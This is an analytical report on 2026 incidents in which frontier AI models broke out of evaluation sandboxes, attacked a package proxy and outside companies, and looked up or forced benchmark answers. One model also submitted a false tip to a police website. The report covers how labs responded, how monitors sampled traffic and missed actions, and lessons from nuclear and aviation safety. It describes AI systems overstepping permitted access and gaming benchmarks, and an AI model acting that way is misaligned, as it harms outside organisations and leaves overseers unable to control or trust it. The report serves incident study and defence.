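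Scores also vary with the harness. In an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, reported by The Decoder, changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, by up to 15. These differences can hide a common flaw, since a laboratory may attribute a rival's surprising score to a better harness when the rival's model has found the answers.

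Repairs to a benchmark do not spread as automatically as the original files. The developers of CVE-Bench released a second version that closed several of the loopholes, but CAISI wrote in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it was still working to adopt that version. Until a tester installs the new version, its models can still use the old loopholes, and scores from before the repair stay in circulation unless somebody checks them. SWE-bench's maintainers had published the transcripts behind its leaderboard scores, so outsiders could check how much the version-history flaw had affected them.

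Publishing answers online is another common weakness. CAISI cites a test by Scale AI in which blocking access to Hugging Face, where many benchmarks are stored, cut models' performance by about 15 per cent. Models were therefore already looking up published answers there in 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's models also went to Hugging Face for answers, and by then they were able to break in.

### What the cases had in common

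The four cases differ in almost every respect that a security engineer would check first.

| Case | Immediate cause | Network setting | Safeguards | Monitoring | Who detected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Unknown flaws in a package proxy, after earlier warnings | Package installation only | Cyber classifiers off | General security alerts | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| AISI, July 2026 | An old risk judgment applied to newer models | Open internet, by choice | Cyber classifiers off | General security monitoring | AISI, on the fourth day |
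| Frontier Security's test of Kimi K3, reported August 2026 | GitHub on the allowlist by mistake | Package sites and GitHub | The model's own training | Researchers examined the run | Frontier Security |
| CAISI's audit, 2025 | Answers within reach and weak graders | Internet access on some benchmarks | Some rules missing from the prompts | Software search of old transcripts | CAISI |

Testers allowed network access for much the same reason each time. OpenAI connected its sandboxes to Artifactory so that models could install packages. AISI opened the internet so that agents could download tools, Frontier wrote its allowlist for package maintenance, and CAISI put SWE-bench Verified online for the same purpose. CAISI reviewed how models used the internet in its tests and found that they most often installed software. The testers had no contractor in common, but each opened a connection to meet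 an ordinary practical need, and models then used it for something else.

This makes CAISI's remedy look less secure than it did in 2025. CAISI decided to run coding tests fully offline and to limit cyber tests to package installation and a list of approved sites, which should stop a model from searching for walkthroughs. But OpenAI's environment was about as strict, and it still failed less than eight months later because the models attacked the package service itself. Frontier's allowlist, the same kind of control, included one site that it should have excluded.

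Unsolvable tasks are a second common element, though a less certain one. OpenAI and AISI found that agents strayed when they could not complete a task or believed they could not. CAISI mentions an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that some leading models cheated in most cases. Testers can look for unsolvable tasks in advance, but they cannot list the unknown flaws in a package server.

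### Separate failures or one outdated assumption

ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* argues against treating the summer's incidents as repeats of the same escape. It attributes OpenAI's case to a new exploit, Anthropic's and Meta's to wrong settings, AISI's to authorisation and Kimi K3's to the integrity of a benchmark. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reached a similar view of the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases, and warned that confusing them could lead organisations to make the wrong repairs. This is a serious practical objection, since a patch for Artifactory would not have helped AISI and a shorter allowlist at Frontier would not have closed the hole at OpenAI.

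Grouping the cases together also distorts how serious they look. Paganini mentions Felony Bench, a website that keeps a running count of such incidents and lists Moonshot alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Moonshot's Kimi K3 read a public file, while OpenAI's models took control of another company's servers.

The opposing view is that testers had set their controls for weaker models and had not updated them. AISI comes close to saying this about itself. OpenAI writes that its controls balanced security and usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time. CAISI's Cybench results also fit this view, because only o3 and GPT-5, the more recent and capable models, found answers online.

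Greater ability does not explain all of the evidence. GPT-4o, one of the older models in CAISI's records, got around the intended task on CVE-Bench by flooding the server with data until it stopped responding. The grader was weak enough that the model needed no new ability to do this. The cheating rates AISI reported also did not rise from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. And OpenAI's research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but did far more of the damage. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents, so a tester who judged it by size or general ability could have underestimated the risk.

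An outdated assumption is also easy to blame after an accident, because almost any control that fails was designed by people who expected less of the models. The explanation is most useful where questioning the assumption would have changed a decision. At AISI it probably would have, since reviewing internet access could have led to tighter limits before 25 July. At OpenAI, a more cautious view of the models might have stopped the run on 27 June, even though nobody yet knew about the flaws the models would use in July. The explanation adds little to the Kimi K3 case, where someone only needed to notice that GitHub was on the list.

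The immediate causes were therefore separate and needed separate repairs, while the outdated assumption helps explain why the two most serious cases went as far as they did. The timing supports this. The two incidents happened within three weeks of each other, in environments with different owners and different network rules, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both. Hugging Face found its intruders before any laboratory had disclosed anything, and AISI's alarm went off during a live test, so the incidents don't appear to cluster merely because one disclosure sent others to search their records.

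## Follow-up record: what organisations checked and changed in 2026

By mid-August 2026, any frontier developer could read about test environments failing in different ways. OpenAI's models had broken out of a sandbox, Irregular had left a connection open by mistake, and AISI had opened one on purpose. The table lists what the affected organisations did about their own systems and what prompted each action.

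| Organisation | Warning | Check and its scope | Finding | Change | Who confirmed the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July | 141,006 cyber test runs | Three incidents, with a fourth missed | Halt to cyber tests, then a restart with live blocking | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, August to September | Transcripts missing from the July search | About 481 million transcripts, including non-cyber tests and training | The same four incidents and nothing as severe | New pre-release tests for reckless behaviour | Anthropic |
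| Anthropic, October | Claude's actions on real websites | Evaluations and internal use | Four kinds of unintended action | No live internet in internal evaluations | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, July to August | Hugging Face's intrusion and an internal alert | Agents' activity from late May to July | Escapes through a package server, after earlier warnings | Two-week pause of some training, faster alerts planned | OpenAI |
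| OpenAI, September to November | A research model getting limited internet access | Pause covering its most capable models | A gap in containment | No live internet in frontier training, central halt system | OpenAI |
| AISI | Its own security alert on 28 July | All 122 runs of one evaluation | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs | Network limits, live monitoring, redesigned tests | AISI |
| Meta | Irregular's notice, probably in late July | More than 10,000 records of one model's actions | One outside organisation breached | Irregular disabled the faulty test | Irregular |
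| Google | Irregular's notice in late July | No search announced | Three companies breached | Changes to testing, made with Irregular | Google |

Almost every organisation in the last column is vouching for its own work. Outside researchers studied OpenAI's July incident, and METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's for an initial eight weeks. These investigations cover how a model got out, but they don't test whether the next model can.

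### Anthropic's halt and restart

The first row is the best evidence that a warning can lead to repairs, because Anthropic said OpenAI's disclosure prompted its search.

During the halt, Anthropic built a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its sandbox or unexpectedly getting online. It blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and used unreleased models to look for ways out, so that engineers could close them. By 31 August, less than six weeks after the halt, internal and outside cyber tests were running again.

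Anthropic also paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The riskier training environments stayed off for several weeks, and some still needed a manual review at the end of August.

Several of Anthropic's new rules for outside testers correct specific mistakes. Prompts must state which targets and actions are in scope and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. A false claim about the environment in the old prompts had given Claude a reason to think that any website it reached was fake. Testers must also confirm that each challenge has a solution.

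When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcripts with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But Mythos 5 had stopped only after it saw unambiguous evidence. A clear statement of scope in the prompt might therefore have prevented the attack on the company with the matching name, but done less to prevent the PyPI upload.

The rules could also help other laboratories. A contractor that has to seal its sandboxes and monitor its runs for Anthropic has little reason to keep a looser set-up for other clients, so a fix can spread through a shared supplier, as the fault did.

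Anthropic also checked whether its safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. It reported that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour, that the cyber classifiers on its released model Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and that the filters it uses for autonomous coding products would have blocked two. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about the incidents when it ran the checks, and future incidents may differ from them.

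Some changes that look like responses to the July warning began earlier. In April, Anthropic started a company-wide security effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set criteria before going back, and most had done so by early summer. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), an Axios story about the later pause, mentions those criteria, so a reader could easily think the incidents prompted both the security effort and the pause.

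Anthropic admits that the April effort overlooked evaluations, especially outside ones. OpenAI's disclosure seems to have prompted Anthropic, which was already working hard on security, to check this neglected area.

### What a search of cyber tests could not find

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported different problems. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and had submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It had also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal.

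Anthropic then suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) also reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The August rules had blocked internet access by default only for cyber tests, so the suspension extended the restriction to ordinary evaluations.

The July search had little chance of finding the October cases. If a test is supposed to be sealed, a public web address in its transcript is suspicious in itself, and software can search for one. In the October cases, Claude generally seems to have had permission to be online, so public addresses would have been everywhere in the transcripts. To spot the problem, a reviewer had to know what the task allowed and notice that one action went beyond it. The July search also covered only cybersecurity runs and couldn't include anything that happened later.

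The September search was much wider, covering many non-cyber evaluations, training environments and the logs of subagents (helper models that carry out parts of a larger task). But its first stage still looked for signs of internet access, and Anthropic reported only that it had found no other case as severe as the four it knew about. There may be other, less severe cases like October's that the search missed, or that it found but Anthropic did not report.

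In one of the October cases, which dated from July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description. The model left the name and contact fields blank. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), the tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

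Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins, which is fair if severity means damage to computer systems. But a false witness statement could have sent detectives after the wrong person, and for two months nobody told them to disregard it.

Filling in a form also required no unusual ability from the model. When Anthropic widened its internal monitoring in August, it focused on agents running its frontier models. That is a sensible priority, but it can easily miss a small model on an ordinary website.

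Sampling may also have contributed to the delay. The blog ai.rud.is (2026) sets out the rates at which Anthropic's monitors were reading internal traffic as of its August risk report. They read 25 per cent of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2 per cent of other traffic in which a model used tools. If a bad action occurs k times and the monitor reads a share s of the traffic, the chance that it reads at least one of them is:

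1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If 25 per cent of traffic is sampled, an action has to occur three times to have a better than even chance of reaching the monitor at least once, compared with about 350 times if 0.2 per cent is sampled. The monitor then has to recognise the action as wrong, and only about 50 runs a week went on to human reviewers. It is unclear whether the police tip fell into either group, but a single odd action in the traffic sampled at 0.2 per cent would almost certainly have gone unread.

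### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). A month later, one of its research models gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) counts this as the company's second training pause in three months.

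OpenAI's first round of repairs had evidently left at least one way out, because a model escaped in September. But OpenAI reacted very differently this time. On 27 June, its on-call staff had found agents using a package server as a message board and let the test continue. In September, OpenAI halted its most advanced work for 11 days after one model gained only limited access, and it disclosed the escape within about a week.

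OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the controls now in place. Frontier training runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. OpenAI also prepares safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

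The 35-second shutdown is only the last part of the delay. In August OpenAI was aiming to alert its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes. If an alert took that long and someone ordered a halt immediately, the shutdown would take up about 2 per cent of the total time. In June the problem was the decision to let the run continue, not the alert or the shutdown. A rule about when to halt a run might have changed that decision.

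Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the July incident: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, they had more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts to review. They relied heavily on AI agents for this, including one that had taken part in the break-in. Cotra told Axios that the researchers didn't think this agent had deceived them but couldn't confirm it. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, called the AI tools used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable", Gioino reports.

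The researchers' visit also focused mostly on events from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble in May. Evidence about the earlier weeks, when OpenAI could have stopped the tests before anyone outside was hurt, therefore comes largely from the company itself.

Cotra called concentrating only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their goals stay the same, will keep looking for holes. The September escape, about ten weeks after the July one, fits that view, though one event isn't enough to confirm it. The argument also applies to using models to test their own containment, because a model whose goals lead it to escape may also leave some of the holes it finds unreported.

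### AISI's pause and the tests that followed

After its July accident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before restarting them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI had made all three with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI had tightened internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. It could then resume most of its evaluations, about two months after the accident, but it described the changes as a first phase.

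Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) offers a little outside corroboration. It says that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. Anthropic may only be repeating what AISI told it, though, and a policy on internet access is easier to confirm than the quality of a monitor.

AISI had paid attention to sandbox security before the accident. In March, according to the list of posts on its blog, it published a benchmark for testing whether agents can break out of sandboxes. On 7 July it described using frontier models to search its own research platform for wrong settings. Neither kind of check was likely to prevent the accident later that month, because the agents did not need to break out and AISI had deliberately allowed the open connection. To prevent the accident, someone would have had to challenge that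 decision.

AISI also used its experience to design a test for other models. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people install, which is what Mythos 5 had attempted in July. AISI's tighter network protects outsiders from its tests but does not reduce this tendency in newer models.

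Similarly, Anthropic built simulations that drew on two other organisations' failures, the Hugging Face break-in and AISI's accident, and it thanked OpenAI for publishing the details. This may be the most lasting use of a rival's accident report because, unlike a patch to one system, a simulation can be reused on every new model, including models from developers that never had the original problem.

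Anthropic also tested a possible cause that other developers could look for. It trained a model on 80 real training environments where cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, that model was willing to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment did not reproduce Anthropic's own incidents, and another AI model simulated all the results of the tested model's actions. Still, the experiment gives laboratories a reason to check their training tasks as well as their network settings. When Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month in April, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for cheating, broken tasks or wrong settings.

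### The developers that have said little

In July, Anthropic urged other laboratories to search their own records, but their response is hard to trace. Meta's review apparently followed what one model had done in a known incident, and Google has not announced a search beyond Irregular's tests. Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral and the leading Chinese developers do not appear to have announced any search.

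That doesn't mean they did nothing. A company that searched and found nothing has little to gain from announcing it, since people would ask how well it had looked. Some of these companies may never have used Irregular, or may keep their hacking tests offline. Others may have found something and told only the victims. Some may not have looked, or may not have kept the transcripts they would need.

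Google's case shows that a company's silence is little evidence that it had no incident. Until 18 September, Google looked to outsiders much like a company with no incident, although Irregular had told it about one roughly seven weeks earlier. In Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), a syndicated Bloomberg article, Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne warned that there may be victims nobody knows about.

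Anthropic has since made a similar appeal over a different failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company discloses such failures partly to prompt other developers to check for them. It lists whether any will as an open question. According to IANS, Anthropic's October report prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems. The directive could reach developers that share no contractor with Anthropic, but it does not necessarily require them to search old records.

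A developer could resolve much of the uncertainty by briefly stating how many runs it searched, from which months and by what method, even if it found nothing. It could do this without revealing anything about an unreleased model.

### Whether realistic tests need the internet

Irregular's error gave several models internet access by accident, but its chief executive, Dan Lahav, still thinks some tests may require it. Lahav argues in Claims Journal that testers have to get as close as possible to the threat they are trying to measure. He and others suggest giving certain models controlled access to realistic online environments, which could include the internet. This would be a major change for security companies, which have spent a generation testing dangerous software in sealed sandboxes so that it can't harm anyone.

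Irregular sells realistic tests, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the concern is serious. If a model looks weaker offline than it is, its developer may release it with too few safeguards. Chan, who has no such interest, suggested in a related complaint that published evaluations may not represent the conditions in which laboratories use their models.

Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, thinks it is too late to stop testing models online, since it is already happening "intentionally or not". That accurately describes the summer of 2026, but it is a weak reason to continue, because the organisations that models might attack in the next test haven't agreed to take part.

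Testers have moved towards closed networks. Anthropic now keeps outside cyber tests offline by default and considers exceptions only after it and the tester have worked out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope. AISI stopped using open access as its standard, and OpenAI took its frontier training offline.

The dispute is largely about how much an internet connection changes a test's result, and neither Lahav nor Charosky gives a figure. A tester could measure the effect by giving the same model the same tasks with and without a connection. However, a lower offline score can mean that the model is cheating less, in which case the offline test is the more accurate one. In Scale AI's 2025 test, blocking access to Hugging Face cut scores by about 15 per cent, but only on the roughly 3 per cent of questions whose answers models had been finding there.

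Models in CAISI's tests mostly went online to install software, and a tester can reduce that need by loading common packages into the sandbox beforehand. This is less realistic than letting the model choose any tool, but it removes the package server that OpenAI's models attacked.

If testers use imitations of the internet, a model may mistake the real internet for one. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the research model spent a long time checking whether its connection was real and wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. That mistake becomes more reasonable as testers build convincing replicas more often. Replicas would be safer in a sandbox with no outside connection, where a model that guessed wrong could do no damage.

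### What a before-and-after record can show

Anthropic has reported more incidents of its own than any other developer, and it has also described the widest search. The two facts are connected:

incidents found = incidents that happened × share of records searched × chance of recognising one

Suppose two laboratories each had ten incidents and would recognise 80 per cent of those they looked at. If one searched 90 per cent of its records, it would find about seven, while the other, searching 1 per cent, would probably find none. Ranking them by fewest published incidents would therefore put the less thorough laboratory first.

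Repeated searches can give a rough idea of what one laboratory has missed. Ecologists use a similar method to count animals by catching them twice. They multiply the two catches and divide by the number of animals that appear in both. Anthropic's July search found three incidents and its September search found four, including the same three:

3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4

The four incidents found are best treated as a minimum for incidents of that severity. The method implies that there were no more to find, but it assumes that the two searches were independent, and they were not. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it began the second search, and it used AI to read transcripts both times. An incident that was hard to recognise in one search was probably hard to recognise in the other.

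It is also hard to tell from later results whether a repair worked. If Anthropic's original rate of about 1 bad run in 23,500 had not changed, the company would still have a 5 per cent chance of seeing no bad runs in the next 70,000. It would therefore need at least that many clean runs, all thoroughly checked, before it could be reasonably confident that the rate had fallen. Four of the six bad runs came from the same scenario, so the runs were not independent and the true number is higher. If the sandbox now has no internet connection, a clean record is evidence that the connection is closed, but little evidence of whether the model would behave better if someone opened it again.

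The cases are better evidence of what prompted a particular search than of how often warnings lead to discoveries. Anthropic cited OpenAI's disclosure, began looking two days later and found a fault it hadn't known about, so it is reasonable to conclude that the disclosure caused the discovery. But AISI could read the same disclosure and still began its open-internet tests four days later. To estimate how often warnings work, researchers would need to know what every laboratory did after 21 July, including those that looked and found nothing and those that never looked.

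## Other industries: learning from someone else's accident

Frontier AI has too few laboratories and known incidents for anyone to measure how often one company's failure makes another safer. Older industries have longer records, and official inquiries have sometimes traced how a warning passed from person to person. One such inquiry followed the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Eighteen months earlier, a very similar accident had begun at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio but stopped before it did serious damage.

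### From Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island

Babcock & Wilcox had supplied the reactors at both plants. In these reactors, water under high pressure carries heat away from the fuel, and a tank called the pressuriser keeps the pressure steady. If the pressure gets too high, a relief valve on the tank opens. It should close again once the pressure drops.

In September 1977 the valve at Davis-Besse stuck open. The reactor was losing water, but the level in the pressuriser rose because steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water into it. The operators apparently took the high level to mean there was too much water, and interfered with the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so nothing serious followed.

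Operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake on 28 March 1979, with the reactor close to full power. An indicator light suggested that the relief valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. Water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours. The operators, worried about overfilling the system, cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Water no longer covered much of the core, and the metal casing failed on about 90 per cent of the fuel rods. Little radiation reached the public, but estimates of the cost ranged from about $1 billion to $1.86 billion.

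A presidential commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. The most useful warning would therefore have been about how to read the water level, and several people could have given it.

| Who knew | When | What became of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| An official at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator | January 1978 | The NRC did not notify plant operators |
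| A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox | About February 1978 | The engineer asked for clearer instructions to operators, but the company sent none |
| An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another power company | Wrote to Babcock & Wilcox in April 1978 | The manufacturer took nine months to reply and did not tell its customers |
| Staff at Three Mile Island, whose own relief valve had stuck open | About a year before the accident | They installed the misleading indicator light |

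Babcock & Wilcox had seen relief valves stick open at its plants nine times before the accident, and had not told its customers about that either. One of its engineers wrote in an internal memo that the Davis-Besse event could well have damaged the fuel if the reactor had been at full power.

The Davis-Besse warning completed two of the six steps between one organisation's failure and another's repair. People detected the failure and a few understood it, but nobody told the other plants. The NRC was concentrating on large pipe breaks, although its own 1975 risk study had found small leaks much more likely. A stuck valve at low power probably looked minor to anyone who was thinking about burst pipes.

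The commission found that the manufacturer could have prevented the accident by acting on its engineer's request. Even if it had, the warning might have stopped at Three Mile Island, where analysts with no nuclear background screened reports from other plants. The reports sometimes took months to reach the training department and often waited there for several more. The department held only one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience. A plant can also learn the wrong thing from its own near miss. The staff had made a repair after theirs, but the indicator light did not show whether the valve had closed.

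Devanney recounts in *TMI Lessons* that the plant's operator later sought four billion dollars from the NRC, arguing that the NRC had caused the loss by staying silent about Davis-Besse. The NRC rejected the complaint. A body that collects warnings can expect similar claims when it fails to pass one on.

### The nuclear operators' institute

The companies that ran US nuclear plants responded in 1979 by founding and funding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the institute's main programmes include on-site evaluations of every plant, training and accreditation, and analysing and sharing information about events. Each addresses a point at which the earlier warning failed or might have failed. INPO's analysts can circulate a lesson that a manufacturer has kept to itself, and its inspectors can check whether a plant has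 acted on it.

Jack Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power and a harsh critic of the NRC, argues that INPO exists because of liability law, although no law created it directly. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the plants' owners in effect insure one another against a severe accident, and he argues that Three Mile Island made them realise how much this could cost them. Membership of INPO is voluntary in theory, but Devanney says a plant that didn't belong would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. A company therefore can't easily benefit from other plants' warnings while refusing the inspections.

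This is a rough version of the payment scheme that Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn proposed for computer security. Such a scheme requires knowledge of members' risks, and INPO's inspectors, who were experienced plant operators according to Devanney, could supply some of it.

The people whose plants INPO inspects also govern it. INPO described its board as twelve chief executives and two presidents of member companies. An advisory council drawn mainly from outside the industry meets periodically but can only advise. Devanney considers INPO far more effective than the NRC. That is hard to test, because the NRC tightened its rules after the accident and INPO covers every US plant, which leaves no comparison group.

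### Confidential reports in aviation

Airlines had suffered a similar failure more than four years before Three Mile Island. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. According to a NASA newsletter, United had just started an anonymous reporting programme for its staff, and the airline warned its own pilots.

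NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that no system existed for sending such a warning to other airlines. United had told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But in an article from AOPA, a private pilots' association, Linda Connell of NASA recalls that the FAA did not know what to do with the information.

The FAA opened its own reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in the first six months. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, a paper on aviation's reporting systems, says this was probably because people hesitate to describe their mistakes to an authority that can punish them. The FAA therefore agreed to pay for a system run by NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences. That system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, began work in April 1976.

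Pilots, controllers, mechanics and anyone else can send NASA a report. The form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. It then removes anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA may not use the report to punish anyone, unless it describes a crime or an accident. NASA forwards those reports to the authorities with the names attached.

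The receipt matters if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way. It can still record the violation, but under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) it will not fine the reporter or suspend the reporter's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
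- the person sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the time when they knew or should have known about it.

The immunity is narrow, but it gives a pilot who has made an honest mistake a reason to report it before the deadline, so NASA usually hears about it while the details are fresh.

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that can correct a hazard, or about one alert for every 280 reports, so most of the work is sorting. The reports contributed to a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents its reporting system has prevented. Because people choose what to report, a rise in reports about one hazard may mean only that more people have started to mention it.

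An airline can receive another airline's warning and not act on it. British Airways recommended a change to the Concorde's water deflector in 1995. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that Air France had never made the change.

### Measuring whether firms learn from one another

Case histories give a biased picture, because people investigate the warnings that failed and rarely notice one that prevented a disaster. Statistical studies can reduce this bias by following a whole industry, including the firms that had no disaster. They typically fit an equation of this kind:

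later failure rate = a × own past experience + b × others' past experience + other factors

If b is negative, firms fail less often as other firms gain experience, measured either in accidents or in years of operation. Researchers interpret this as learning. That interpretation can be wrong, because technology and regulation also improve over the years, and a firm can become safer without learning anything from its rivals.

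Rocket launches offer some of the clearest evidence. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) used records of orbital launches worldwide from 1957 to 2004 to separate the effects of failed and successful launches. The more launches an organisation had lost, the more likely its later launches were to succeed. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and forgot those lessons more slowly. According to Winnipeg Agilist's *Celebrate Failure Part 1* (2012), a blog post that quotes the paper's discussion, they also found strong evidence that organisations learned from others' failures, but no evidence that they learned from others' successes. If the apparent learning from others were only general technical progress, one would expect others' successes to help too.

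Organizations seem to learn more from nearby failures. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, studied whether other institutions' troubles helped US commercial banks survive. Failures and near-failures in a bank's own area helped more than distant ones, whether the troubled institution was another bank or a thrift, a savings institution that mainly makes home loans. A nearby failure is easier to hear about and more likely to have causes that apply locally. But it also removes a competitor, which can help the remaining banks survive even if they learn nothing, so survival is a less direct measure of learning than an accident rate.

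A firm's safety record affects where it looks for lessons. Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, analysed the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. Railroads benefited more from their own experience when their accident rate was close to their aspiration level, roughly the rate they expected of themselves, and more from other railroads' experience when it was far from that level. A company that thinks its safety record is normal may therefore be slow to look at other companies' records.

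The most detailed of these studies is Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*. They followed 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997, a period with 1,346 accidents and serious incidents, and asked which kinds of past event reduced an airline's later rate. They sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured their variety:

variety = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. Variety is 0 if every cause falls in one category, and about 1.39 if the causes are divided equally among four.

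Airlines averaged 4.07 events per 100,000 departures. That rate was later 1.66 lower for an airline whose recent events were one standard deviation more varied in their causes, but only about 0.2 lower for one with one standard deviation more events. An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of how variety might help. One of the airline's pilots had taken off without de-icing the plane, and within a year a maintenance crew had forgotten to replace covers on two engines. The events looked unrelated until the airline asked what they had in common and found that its staff were under pressure to leave on time. If both events had involved de-icing, the airline might only have made its de-icing rule stricter.

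That result concerns an airline's own accidents. To study how airlines learn from each other, Haunschild and Sullivan divided them into specialists, which fly few types of aircraft, and generalists, which fly many. Specialists learned from the variety in their own accidents but showed no benefit from the industry's accumulated experience. Generalists showed the reverse. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that generalists, which are mostly large, have better access to information about other airlines, have staff to analyse it and face more pressure from regulators.

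They measured industry experience by the total miles all airlines had flown, so the measure also captures better aircraft and stricter rules. The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Among generalists, each doubling of total miles was associated with about two fewer events per 100,000 departures. The total doubled about four times during the study, which implies a drop of about eight, yet generalists averaged only 2.82. The contrast between the two groups is more informative than the size of the effect.

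### Who carries the lesson

Firms may learn from a rival's accident without studying it themselves. *No Firm Is an Island* notes that after a serious failure, organizations that deal with the whole industry also draw lessons and press every firm to change. In a statistical study, the results of that pressure could easily look like firms learning on their own.

Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours?*, tried to separate these routes by studying freight railroads over the same 27 years. A railroad could analyse its own accidents, copy another railroad's response, adopt recommendations from an outside agency that had investigated a particular accident, or follow new rules based on patterns across the industry. Railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own, but they did so largely through outside recommendations and regulation. Recommendations also helped more than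 the agencies' analyses, so telling a railroad what to change apparently worked better than only explaining what had gone wrong elsewhere.

This fits the Davis-Besse case. Several engineers had analysed the event correctly, but no plant received an instruction.

### How AI laboratories compare

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few firms and common suppliers. The operator of Three Mile Island hired the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, for part of its training, and the commission found that the company's instructors did not know the plant's exact procedures. Anthropic and Irregular had a similar gap between the prompts and the network settings. When two companies divide the work like this, each can assume the other has checked.

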